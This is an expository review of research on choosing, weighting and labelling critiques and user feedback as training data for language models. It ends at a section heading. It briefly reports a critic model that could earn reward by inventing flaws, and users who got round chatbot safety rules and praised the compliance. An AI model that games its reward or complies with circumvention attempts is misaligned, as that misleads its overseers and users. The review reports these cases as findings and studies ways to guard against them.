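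Newer AI reviewers miss fewer bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source code changes with human-confirmed bugs. Between February and July 2026, the share of bugs that the best reviewer caught in its top five comments rose from 47.7% to 71.9%. The test didn't measure how often reviewers reported bugs that didn't exist, so the gain might have come with more false alarms, although the five-comment limit leaves less room for them.

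Developers of AI systems for mathematics have added separate checks on critiques. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a critic that was rewarded for predicting the scores experts gave to proofs. It could therefore earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it reported. The developers added a second model to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a similar step, which deletes false objections from the critic's report on a solution. Developers could check human critiques in the same way before training on them.

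### Giving experienced reviewers more weight

If checking every critique is too expensive, developers can give more weight to people who are likely to be right. Experience predicted usefulness in some of the code review studies, and Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, built it into training. They kept the critiques of inexperienced reviewers but made them count for less. For each comment, the model minimises

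loss = e^(1 + s) × Σ −log p(token | code, earlier tokens)

where s measures the reviewer's experience, for instance as a share of all earlier commits to that part of the project. The difference in weight is modest. A comment from someone who made a third of the commits counts about 40% more than one from a newcomer.

Lin and colleagues trained 12 models on the same 141,259 comments, weighting the comments by experience. Each model used one of four measures of experience at one of three levels, from a single folder to the whole project. They compared these models with one that gave every comment equal weight. Two annotators who had worked as software engineers developed the labelling rules together, and one of them then labelled most of the output without knowing which model had written each comment. The averages in the table are calculated from the published results. The best results come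 from different models.

| Out of 100 generated comments | Equal weights | Average of the 12 | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable to the code | 42 | 48 | 54 |
| Suggests a fix | 27 | 32 | 42 |
| Concerns a functional fault | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Makes the human reviewer's point | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Confused question | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Question about a design or coding choice | 4 | 8 | 10 |

The best results overstate the benefit because, with 12 models and 100 comments each, some will do well by chance. On average, weighting still improves results on every measure, though only slightly on matching the human reviewer. A comment is "applicable" if the author could improve the code by addressing it. This is closer to correctness than specificity is, but the fault an applicable comment reports may not exist.

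Experience weighting made confused questions rarer and questions about why the author had chosen a particular approach more common, apparently because experienced reviewers ask better questions. Nobody had to sort the questions to get this result, whereas a rule that dropped all questions would have removed both kinds.

An earlier version of the method used a cut-off instead, repeating comments in the training data if they came from reviewers responsible for at least 5% of a project's commits, reviews or both. The three resulting models wrote 38, 40 and 44 applicable comments out of 100, about as many as a model trained with equal weights. This suggests that gradual weights make better use of reviewers' experience than a cut-off does.

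### Checking support and agreement

When nothing is known about the critics, developers can check whether several of them agree. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this at NVIDIA with the human feedback from HelpSteer3. Their method, reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, turns each piece of feedback into principles that a response either satisfies or doesn't. If a person writes that some code fixes the problem but needs more comments, the principles might be "resolves the issue: yes" and "includes inline comments: no".

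A language model extracted the principles and had to quote the words that supported each one. Wang and colleagues then discarded most of them in four steps:

- They removed principles whose quotation didn't closely match anything in the feedback (2.2%).
- They removed "helpfulness" (4.5%), because every piece of feedback began with an overall verdict on how helpful the response was.
- They removed principles that a response only partly satisfied (13.8%), since "partly" can mean anything from 10% to 90%.
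- They kept a principle only if each of the other people who had reviewed the response had raised one with nearly the same meaning, as measured by a model that compares texts.

The last step was by far the strictest. About 100,000 principles remained of the original 1.2 million, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Wang and colleagues used these to train a reward model that judges whether a response satisfies a given principle, and tried looser and stricter matching as well:

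| Similarity required | Training examples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95,000 | 82.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.8 | 33,000 | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.9 | 11,000 | 81.9% | 73.7% |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a reward model rates correct answers above incorrect ones. A conventional reward model trained on preferences between the same responses scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench. Filtering for agreement helped up to a point, after which the loss of data seems to have outweighed the gain in quality.

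None of these steps establishes that the feedback is true. The quotation check makes sure that the model hasn't attributed to the critic something they didn't say, and three volunteers who reviewed a sample confirmed that 88.9% of the extracted principles were faithful to the feedback. The agreement step would keep a misconception that all the reviewers share. It removes one person's quirks, along with anything that only one person noticed. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 50% chance of spotting a subtle bug. When one of them reports it, the chance that both others do too is 25%, so the filter would usually discard the report.

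The method also removes much of the specificity that a criteria filter would select for. More than half of the principles are single words, such as "clarity", with no location or proposed change. They were still enough to train a strong reward model, which has to score a response but not explain how to repair it. A critic model would need the missing detail to explain the repair.

### What it costs to know

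The main objection to checking correctness first is the labor it requires. The students who worked for Ryu and colleagues spent 244 hours on 657 review points, or about 22 minutes per point. At that rate, checking the 117,739 code review comments that Liu and colleagues filtered for about $50 would take almost 44,000 hours. A code comment is probably quicker to check than a criticism of a scientific paper, but checking them all would still be far more expensive than filtering them.

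Models could do some of the work. Ryu and colleagues found only moderate agreement between the experts and eight leading models of the time, with scores of 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement improved when the models judged one premise at a time, and newer models may well do better. Experts don't always agree with each other either. When three developers labelled 60 AI review comments for Pereira and colleagues, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

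A strict check can also discard most of the data. Yang and colleagues wanted human comments that identified real bugs which the code's author then fixed. They used automatic rules to remove short, rejected and machine-written comments, then sampled 8,639 of the remaining discussions. A model kept 865 of them, or 10%. Many of the discarded discussions may have contained correct remarks about naming, style or tests.

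Defenders of the criteria can reply that specificity makes checking possible. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a critique as valid only if it comes with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier can check within a fixed budget. The correct comment on the averaging function provides one, because a verifier can call the function on an empty list and see whether it crashes. The mistaken comment can also be tested, by making the suggested edit and then averaging 2 and 4. No such test exists for "This could be more robust".

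*Veritas* (2026) describes a full sequence of such checks for reports of faults in the programs that grade AI agents. The file and line cited in a report must exist and contain the code the report describes. The report can then fail on any of six grounds, including misread code, invented numbers and behaviour that the designers intended. Finally, the system runs a counterexample against the actual grading program, and only this step confirms a fault.

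On this view, developers should apply the criteria first and then check the critiques that pass. This would make correctness much easier to establish for code, but it would discard vague comments that point to a real fault, because a comment can be true even if nobody can check it. It also requires a decisive test, and the dispute over Marta's second cup has none.

A more practical problem with experience weighting is that it requires records of past work, which don't exist for most people who rate chatbot answers. Lin and colleagues could calculate their weights because public projects record who wrote and reviewed what, and the training data alone required about 8.3 million commits and 3.5 million closed pull requests (proposed changes). Chatbot raters may be anonymous and work across many subjects. If each rater at least has a stable identifier, developers could mix in work with planted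 faults, as Saunders and McAleese did, and give more weight to raters who find the faults without inventing others. The resulting scores would apply only to similar work, since a good record on planted bugs is a poor guide to how well someone judges a short story.

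## The case for keeping imperfect feedback

A programmer who receives the comment "nice, much cleaner" spends time reading it but has nothing to act on. Much of what programmers dislike about weak comments is this wasted time, which isn't a concern when a model reads them. Processing each comment also costs little. GPT-3.5 sorted the CodeReviewer dataset for less than a twentieth of a cent per comment. On this view, standards meant to save busy people time are the wrong ones for choosing training data, and AI developers should look for training methods that can use comments a programmer would skip.

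Even if weak feedback is quick to read, it can still harm a model in training. A programmer can ignore a useless comment, but ordinary training adjusts the model a little for every example. Weak feedback is harmless only if the training method can give it no weight or the model can learn something true from it.

### What a criteria filter would discard

A strict filter could discard much of the feedback that real users give. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a model to assess the first piece of feedback in each of a large set of real chatbot conversations. The feedback was relevant, specific, actionable and clear about what was wrong in only 50.4% of the conversations, compared with 97.0% when another model played the user. Experiments with simulated users may therefore reveal little about the feedback that such a filter would remove.

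Developers rated praise among the least useful comments because it calls for no change, but a model also has to learn what to leave alone. One component of Li and colleagues' system reads a draft answer and either suggests a refinement or approves the draft. When they removed the examples of approval from the component's training data, the share of prompts on which the system followed every instruction fell from 69.7% to 57.6%. However, a model constructed those examples, and the system discards praise from users. The experiment suggests that models need to see work that should stay as it is, but it doesn't show that praise reliably identifies such work.

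Questions can show where a piece of work is unclear. A reader who asks "Can this list ever be empty?" found the code unclear, even if the code is right. This claim is plausible but has much less evidence to support it. Two of the main studies of real chatbot feedback include users' requests for missing information but group them with corrections and complaints, so the results don't show what questions contribute.

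Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested overall judgements more directly in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, plant errors in them, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a vital detail. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers using feedback that varied in detail. The table shows how often the models repaired the planted error.

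| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (a small model) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| States only that there is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| States what the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| States how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Stating only that something was wrong helped both models, but gave about a third of the benefit of explaining the fix. The complaints were also always true because every answer contained a planted error, whereas a real user who writes "this is wrong" may be mistaken.

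In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested training on comments that offer no fix. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and simulated user comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". A model rewrote each solution using the comment and was then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had located the errors beforehand, so the comments were accurate. Jin and colleagues compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so their results don't show how much it would have gained from rewrites made without comments.

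### Training with feedback as a condition

Luo and colleagues' method, which makes feedback part of the model's input, gives the model a way to learn from a bad answer without imitating it. For mathematics, the procedure is as follows:

1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writes eight answers to each problem.
2. The researchers drop problems where all eight answers are right or all are wrong. From each remaining problem they take one right answer and one wrong one.
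3. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, writes feedback on both answers.
4. The Qwen model trains to reproduce each answer when it sees the problem with that answer's feedback in front of it.
5. The researchers collect the favourable feedback into a pool. They put a random item from the pool in front of each new problem, and the model writes four answers that ought to earn such feedback.
6. GPT-5-nano writes fresh feedback on these answers, and the model trains on each answer together with the feedback it actually received. The last two steps then repeat.

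In both training steps, the model minimises

loss = −Σ log p(token t | feedback, problem, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Right and wrong answers count equally. If the model aims for "correct and clear" and gets the sum wrong, the answer enters the training data with the criticism it earned, so the model learns to associate that answer with criticism instead of with praise.

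The model learned to distinguish favourable from unfavourable feedback, and training on wrong answers did not stop it from giving right ones. With favourable feedback placed before each problem, it solved 68.5% of a standard set of 500 problems, up from 63.8% before training. With feedback that called the answer incoherent and incomplete, it solved 17.1%.

Luo and colleagues compared their method with imitation of correct answers only, and with reinforcement learning on numerical scores from GPT-5-nano. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks and three of general reasoning:

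| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitation of correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback as a condition, steps 1 to 4 | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitation of correct answers, then reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback as a condition, all steps | 38.7% | 47.8% |

After the first four steps, discarding the wrong answers worked slightly better than keeping them with their feedback. The complete method roughly matched the best results from numerical scores. This shows that written feedback can replace numerical scores, but it had little advantage over them on these tests.

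The choice of training method mattered far more. When Luo and colleagues trained the model to write the same kind of brief feedback, instead of using it as a condition, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Feedback that helps in one method can therefore seriously harm performance in another. The test measured problem solving rather than critique quality, so it doesn't show that the model became a bad critic.

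### Reviewer style and user style

Luo and colleagues also tested how polished the feedback needs to be. GPT-5-nano wrote two versions of the feedback on each answer, one in the casual words of an ordinary user and one in the style of a professional reviewer. A typical user-style comment was "I'm not completely sure about the logic", followed by a remark that the final number looked right. In the reviewer style, a mixed verdict was that the result was correct but the reasoning was unclear and incomplete.

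The untrained model averaged 27.0% accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks. Training with reviewer-style feedback throughout raised this to 35.3%, and training with the more casual user-style feedback throughout raised it to 32.8%. User-style feedback therefore produced about 70% of the gain from reviewer-style feedback (5.8 of 8.3 points). The difference between the styles is no larger than the effect of some routine technical choices. Halving the training batch raised accuracy by 2.4 points, and collecting answers to more problems between updates raised it by 3.4, to the 38.7% in the table above.

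GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of feedback in a single response about the same answer, so the result is more about style than about the noise in real human feedback. The casual remarks express the model's own judgement in plainer words. Real users, however, may praise a wrong answer because they can't check it, or complain about a right one because they wanted something else. Luo and colleagues say their method needs feedback to be "non-deceptive" rather than detailed, and making the wording casual doesn't test that condition.

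The published examples of reviewer-style feedback praise or criticise an answer's clarity and logic without naming a faulty step or asking for a change, so they aren't specific in the code review sense either. A filter that applied the code review criteria strictly would have rejected them, yet they were enough to raise accuracy by more than eight points. This is probably the best evidence in the experiment for keeping overall judgements.

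### Training on real users' replies

Real chatbot conversations contain a lot of unsolicited feedback. Jin and colleagues had a model classify the user messages in WildChat, a public set of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, the user retried an earlier request with some feedback, and only 1.25% were praise. Another 40% were new requests, which may contain no feedback on the previous answer.

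Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of such feedback improves training. They collected answers that had drawn complaints or corrections in WildChat and in LMSYS, a set of conversations from a site where people compare chatbots. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, to write two sets of new answers, one based only on the original request and the other based also on the old answer and the user's reply. They trained two older 7-billion-parameter models on each set and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. GPT-4 scored both tests.

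| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, without feedback | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, without feedback | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the content of feedback raised the MT-Bench score in three of four cases but lowered the WildBench score in all four, once by almost 20 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already make clear what the user wants. Training on feedback teaches a model to guess what users leave unsaid, which may make it worse at following a request as written.

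In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and replies that it should be vegan. The reply is specific, actionable and true of that user, but a model trained on the revised answer learns to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback, it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who makes the same request. Checking whether feedback is specific and actionable would not identify the rest.

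Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless think the earlier result understates the benefit of feedback, because AI judges often miss the improvements it brings. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with real feedback and 70% without it. In cases where only the revision made with feedback succeeded, a stronger Gemini model compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and chose the successful one just 34% of the time.

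This is a fair warning about AI judges, but it doesn't overturn the WildBench results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revision, not training, and on real conversations their automatic check for resolved complaints agreed poorly with a human annotator (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). The tests with planted errors support the warning more firmly, because agreement there was 0.81. In those tests, when Gemini 3 Flash wrote both revisions and only one fixed the error, the judge chose the repaired answer just 54.6% of the time.

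Jin and colleagues found that feedback content helped most when the test resembled the users' own conversations. They had a model rewrite answers using the users' replies, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. They trained a second version the same way, except that it rewrote the answers without seeing the replies. OpenAI's o3 model compared both versions' answers with ChatGPT's originals, considering each user's apparent preferences. The version with feedback won 52.0% of the time and the version without it 46.3%, up from 32.5% before training. On two general tests, the versions scored within about one point of each other. Most of the benefit therefore came from rewriting and preference training, and the feedback mainly helped the model learn what particular users liked.

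Even this gain depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues report that the model improved by 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the general ones with filtering, but by 2.5 and 3.3 without it. Their filter used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Because it scored the results of the feedback rather than its wording, it resembles an outcome filter more than a criteria filter. Supporters can still argue that vague replies were worth keeping until a model had tried to use them.

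Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a method with some built-in protection against useless replies. They measure how much the user's next message changes the probability of each word in the model's previous answer, the same calculation that Kara and Ersoy used with critiques. In one example, a user who had requested an email next asked "What is 27*4?". The changes in probability were close to zero, so training on that message would barely have changed the model.

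They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback, and separately on 14,000 chosen at random:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
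| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the random conversations helped somewhat and did little harm, as supporters of imperfect feedback would hope. Training on the same number of selected conversations gave better results on all five tests, so a developer who can train on only 14,000 conversations should choose them carefully. But the selected conversations were chosen for signs of dissatisfaction, corrections and requests for revision, which is a much looser standard than requiring feedback to be specific and actionable.

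### When praise teaches the wrong lesson

Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but errors that most users share don't. Praise is especially prone to shared errors. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers went to users who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and were pleased when it complied. Training a model to repeat whatever earns praise would teach it to comply with such requests more often.

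Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, shows how politeness can mislead a model too. A small model tried to buy products in a simulated shop each day, and trained each night on the attempts that a second model judged successful from the customer's reaction. After the shopping model bought nothing, one customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second model gave this reaction the top score, so the shopping model trained on the failed attempt.

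Kongsilp ran this experiment five times. In three runs, one to three such lessons on the first night made the shopping model almost stop buying anything, and it never recovered. An improved judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%, but it also missed more genuine approval. With this judge, four of five runs stayed close for two weeks to a model that learned from the true outcomes.

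Interpreting customers' reactions more accurately can't help when the customers don't know the outcome. In a simulated customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking correctly. They thanked it sincerely and the judge understood them correctly, but 80% of the resulting lessons were failures. Because all these customers were simulated and the models were very small, the rates may not carry over to real products. The mechanism probably does, because people often thank an assistant before they can check its work.

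### Dropping, weighting and labelling

Developers who distrust some of their feedback can give it less weight in training instead of discarding it, as Lin and colleagues did with comments from inexperienced reviewers.

Suppose an archive has 400 clear critiques, 5% of them wrong, and 600 vague ones, 25% of them wrong. If a model trains on all of them, 17% of its data is wrong. Giving the vague critiques half weight lowers that share to about 14%. Dropping them lowers it to 5% but leaves only 400 examples. Half weight therefore reduces the error only modestly when the doubtful group is large.

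There is little evidence on weighting. Lin and colleagues' weights helped, but they depended on who wrote a comment, not on how vague it was. Kongsilp gave lukewarm approval such as "OK, that works" half the weight of praise, but didn't compare this with giving it full weight or leaving it out.

A label keeps the example at full weight and tells the model what kind of example it is. Luo and colleagues' feedback works this way, since it marks a bad answer as bad. Li and colleagues label the parts of each message separately. A correction that any good answer would need becomes part of the model's normal behaviour. An optional request, such as an analogy from cooking, trains the separate component that suggests refinements only where they seem relevant. Anything with no clear lesson for the original task, including pure reactions, is left out. They tested three ways of treating the optional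 requests:

| Treatment of optional requests | Simulated feedback: MemoryBench | Real feedback: IFEval | Real feedback: AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, with a separate label | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Drop | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Treat like necessary corrections | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |

Keeping the optional requests and labeling them worked best on all three tests. Dropping them did about as well as treating them like corrections. The full system can also revise its answer once before the user sees it, which the version that drops optional requests can't do, so part of the advantage may come from that revision.

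Labels don't solve the problem of shared errors. If a user praises a wrong answer, the label files that answer under "correct". Treating training as a simple average makes the difficulty clear. If each critique's lesson is the truth plus a shared error b and an independent error with variance σ², the expected squared error after averaging n critiques is

b² + σ²/n

More data reduces the random error in an average of critiques, but not the error they share. If each critique's random error has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 400 critiques with no shared error gives a mean squared error of 0.0025. Averaging a mixed set of 1,000 with a shared error of 0.1 gives 0.011, more than four times as much, and doubling the mixed set to 2,000 only lowers it to 0.0105. Training a model is more complicated than taking an average, but this is why a smaller clean set can be better than a larger mixed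 one.

Shared errors can also grow during training. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote shorter answers when prompted for ones that would be praised as concise. GPT-5-nano then generated praise for the shorter answers, which kept shrinking as training became unstable. Luo and colleagues stopped this by removing feedback about length from the conditions, so even a method for keeping all kinds of feedback needed a filter.

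But a clean set can be too small. The four successful runs with Kongsilp's improved judge learned from only about two lessons a day, and no more than 10% of them were failures. Their scores fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 9–22 on day 60. The model that learned from the true outcomes took in about 20 lessons a day and stayed near 62. Scarcity may not fully explain the decline, since some earlier runs held their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons. Kongsilp suggests limiting the model with true outcomes to two lessons a day to see whether its score also falls.

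## How reliably a filter can apply the criteria

For the filter to work, people first have to agree on which critiques are specific and actionable. A model then has to make the same judgements across an archive too large for people to read. If either step fails, the filter will keep the wrong critiques, even if specificity and actionability are the right criteria.

### How far people agree

Raw agreement between two judges can be misleading. If each called 90% of comments good at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

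κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 0 when the judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree on every item.

Correcting for chance can greatly reduce measured agreement. In *TADDLE* (2026), two annotators sorted 90 peer reviews into low and high quality and agreed on 84.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.64. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts judged whether individual points in reviews of Nature-family papers were correct. They agreed on 85.8% of the points, but kappa was only 0.28. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, because the experts considered most points correct. Kappa can be very low when most judgments fall into one category, and another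 chance-corrected measure gave 0.82. Still, the experts often disagreed about which points were wrong, which is a problem for anyone who wants experts to check correctness first.

People agree more about how actionable a comment is than about how specific it is. Sadallah and colleagues had three annotators score 1,430 peer-review comments from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.61 for actionability and 0.44 for grounding and specificity. These annotators were probably more consistent than most, because two had done best among 48 candidates and the third was the study's main author.

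Many of the disagreements on specificity concerned implicit references. For example, the critique "The method is only tested on two datasets" doesn't name a section. Some annotators thought the paper's authors would know where to look, while others wanted an explicit pointer. *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* found a similar gap in feedback on athletes' technique.

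In that 2026 paper, a case study of rock climbing, kappa was 0.60 for actionability and 0.28 for specificity, but the samples were tiny (14 and 24 pieces of feedback).

Agreement is higher when judges answer one yes-or-no question under rules they have worked out together. Centellas-Claros and colleagues had two postgraduate researchers decide independently whether each of 383 code review comments was actionable feedback that a model could be expected to write from the diff alone. Their kappa was 0.758, which corresponds to agreement on about 88% of the comments, since they found roughly half suitable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *LAURA*, a system for generating review comments. Two of them reached a kappa of 0.883 using four written criteria, one of which was that a comment must make sense by itself.

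Practice also improves agreement. When Liu and colleagues labelled 50 comments as valid or noisy, kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.83 after the two annotators discussed their disagreements. Discussing the same comments would be expected to raise agreement on them, so a later test on new comments is better evidence. When they rated how relevant generated comments were to the code, kappa was 0.42 on the first 50 comments and 0.60 on a fresh 50 after discussion.

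### Comments that depend on missing context

Two teams can each be consistent and still disagree about what counts as unsuitable. Using comments from the same dataset, Centellas-Claros and colleagues judged 48% unsuitable and Liu and colleagues 36%. The audit's categories explain most of the gap.

| Why the pair was unsuitable | Pairs | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| The comment calls for no change | 98 | A question that only asks for clarification (56) |
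| The comment depends on missing context | 61 | A comment that nobody could infer from the diff (44) |
| The comment is ambiguous | 25 | Unclear or incomplete wording (20) |

Without the 61 pairs that lack context, the unsuitable share would be 32%, close to Liu's figure.

Those 61 comments may be good, like the advice to call the mean function in the utilities file, but a model given only the diff can't identify what they refer to.

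Context-dependent comments also limit how precise a filter based on these criteria can be. Suppose a filter applied specificity and actionability perfectly, dropping the 98 comments that call for no change and the 25 ambiguous ones. If all 61 context-dependent comments passed, 260 pairs would remain, of which 199 would be suitable, giving a precision of 77%.

Whether such a comment is suitable depends on what the model is shown. Fourteen of the 61 refer to code elsewhere in the same file, so showing the model the whole file might make them usable. Zhang and colleagues supplied some of this context when they prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 to write reviews. They added the title and description of the proposed change, and extended the diff to include the surrounding function where possible. With the full system, 20.0% of GPT-4o's comments fully matched the human reviewer's points. Removing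 the added context lowered that to about 18%, a difference of around eight comments in 384. The effect is small, and it comes from prompting rather than training.

Developers can't always recover the context. Zhang and colleagues built a new dataset partly because existing datasets had removed the links to the original code changes. Without those links, developers can only drop the context-dependent comments or let the model learn to guess.

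### What the audit's filters kept

Centellas-Claros and colleagues then tested whether models could find the suitable pairs. They used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini with three prompts. The first defined valid and noisy comments, the second added criteria for judging them, and the third also described the audit's own categories. Each prompt ran with and without the code, making 12 settings. These are the results on the 383 pairs when the models saw only the comment:

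| Prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo: precision | GPT-3.5-turbo: recall | GPT-4o-mini: precision | GPT-4o-mini: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 76% | 39% | 87% | 20% |
| Definitions and criteria | 71% | 60% | 85% | 27% |
| Definitions, criteria and categories | 65% | 61% | 81% | 41% |

GPT-3.5-turbo with the second prompt kept 167 pairs. The published percentages translate into these counts:

| | Kept | Dropped | Total |
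|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 119 | 80 | 199 |
| Unsuitable | 48 | 136 | 184 |

The filter raised the share of suitable pairs from 52% (199 of 383) to 71% (119 of 167), but it also discarded 80 (40%) of the 199 suitable pairs.

Adding the detailed categories hardly helped, so giving a model the categories is evidently not enough for it to recognise them. GPT-3.5-turbo became less precise and found almost no additional suitable pairs. GPT-4o-mini became less strict, which raised its recall but slightly lowered its precision.

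The models performed worse when they were shown the code. GPT-3.5-turbo's precision with the second prompt fell from 71% to 60%, and its recall from 60% to 55%. GPT-4o-mini rejected more than 90% of the pairs. Yet the models needed the code to catch the 61 context-dependent comments, because judging whether a comment follows from the diff requires reading the diff.

Centellas-Claros and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo was the better filter based on the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which weights precision P and recall R equally. Precision matters more for imitation training on a large archive, so GPT-4o-mini could be the better choice there. With the third prompt, it kept 101 pairs at 81% precision, while GPT-3.5-turbo with the first prompt kept 102 at 76%.

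### Larger and newer models

Both models are far behind the leading ones of 2026, so the audit is better evidence about cheap, old filters than about what current models can do. Even GPT-4o-mini did better in another study. Zhang and colleagues asked it whether each comment was valuable for improving the code and easy to understand, then checked 240 of its answers by hand. They report an "accuracy" of 0.914 and a recall of 0.606. The first figure must be precision, because the filter wrongly rejected 69 of the 175 good comments, and 69 errors in 240 answers limit accuracy to about 71%.

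Part of that advantage came from cleaner data. If s is the share of suitable comments in an archive, r the share of those that the filter keeps, and f the share of unsuitable ones that it wrongly keeps, then

precision = r s / (r s + f (1 − s))

Zhang's filter kept about 61% of the good comments and 15% of the bad ones, in a sample where 73% were good. If it kept good and bad comments at the same rates in the audit's sample, where 52% of comments were suitable, its precision would be about 81%. So developers can't assume that a filter's published precision will hold for their own archive.

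Larger models seem better at using the code. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five models sorted 1,828 OpenDev comments into 17 categories. Seeing the code improved results for the medium-sized and large models but made little difference to the small ones. The best model, Llama 3.1-405B, reached an average F1 of only 46.2 out of 100. It scored 71.4 on comments about visual layout and 62.6 on praise, but 13.2 on logical errors and 10.4 on functional defects, the kind that developers value most. The set included only 12 comments on functional defects, and the people who labelled the comments could read the discussions as well as the code.

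Recognising the form of a comment is easier than scoring its clarity. Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B's labels for 100 code review comments with a consensus between two of the researchers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 on whether a comment prescribed an action, described something or asked for clarification. It was 0.64 on the exact clarity score, though most differences were small. But Llama's clarity scores for a larger set of comments correlated at only about 0.50 with those of two newer models.

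Tests of more recent models on peer review suggest that much of the remaining difficulty comes from judgements that people also disagree on. In *ReviewMap*, Na and Kim (2026) asked models and five people whether each of 470 comments assessed a paper's claims and methods or judged the value of its contribution. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human majority at a kappa of 0.69. A panel of smaller open models reached 0.63, and the people agreed with one another at 0.55. About 30 of the stronger panel's roughly 40 disagreements with the majority were on the 118 comments where the people had disagreed among themselves.

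That task is simpler than judging specificity. When the open models decided whether a reviewer had given explicit evidence for a value judgement, the average kappa between them was only 0.33.

Polished wording can also sway models. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared 674 human peer reviews with 4,044 AI rewrites that changed the wording but kept the content. Scores shifted significantly on 23 of 29 measures meant to capture substance. One measure of actionability rose by 0.29 on a five-point scale, while another barely moved. The stable measures tended to concern concrete content, such as the number of actionable points, and the unstable ones were often general impressions. A filter may therefore be more reliable if it checks whether a comment requests a change, and which one, than if it scores the comment's actionability.

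A model used as a filter is especially likely to misjudge questions. Sadallah and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4o's actionability score was far from the human majority's, and the model's score was lower in 90% of them. It tended to treat questions as vague, even though its instructions said that a question is actionable if it directs the authors to clarify something. A filter with this tendency would probably drop "Shouldn't this handle an empty list?" along with questions that only ask for information.

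### When an imperfect filter pays

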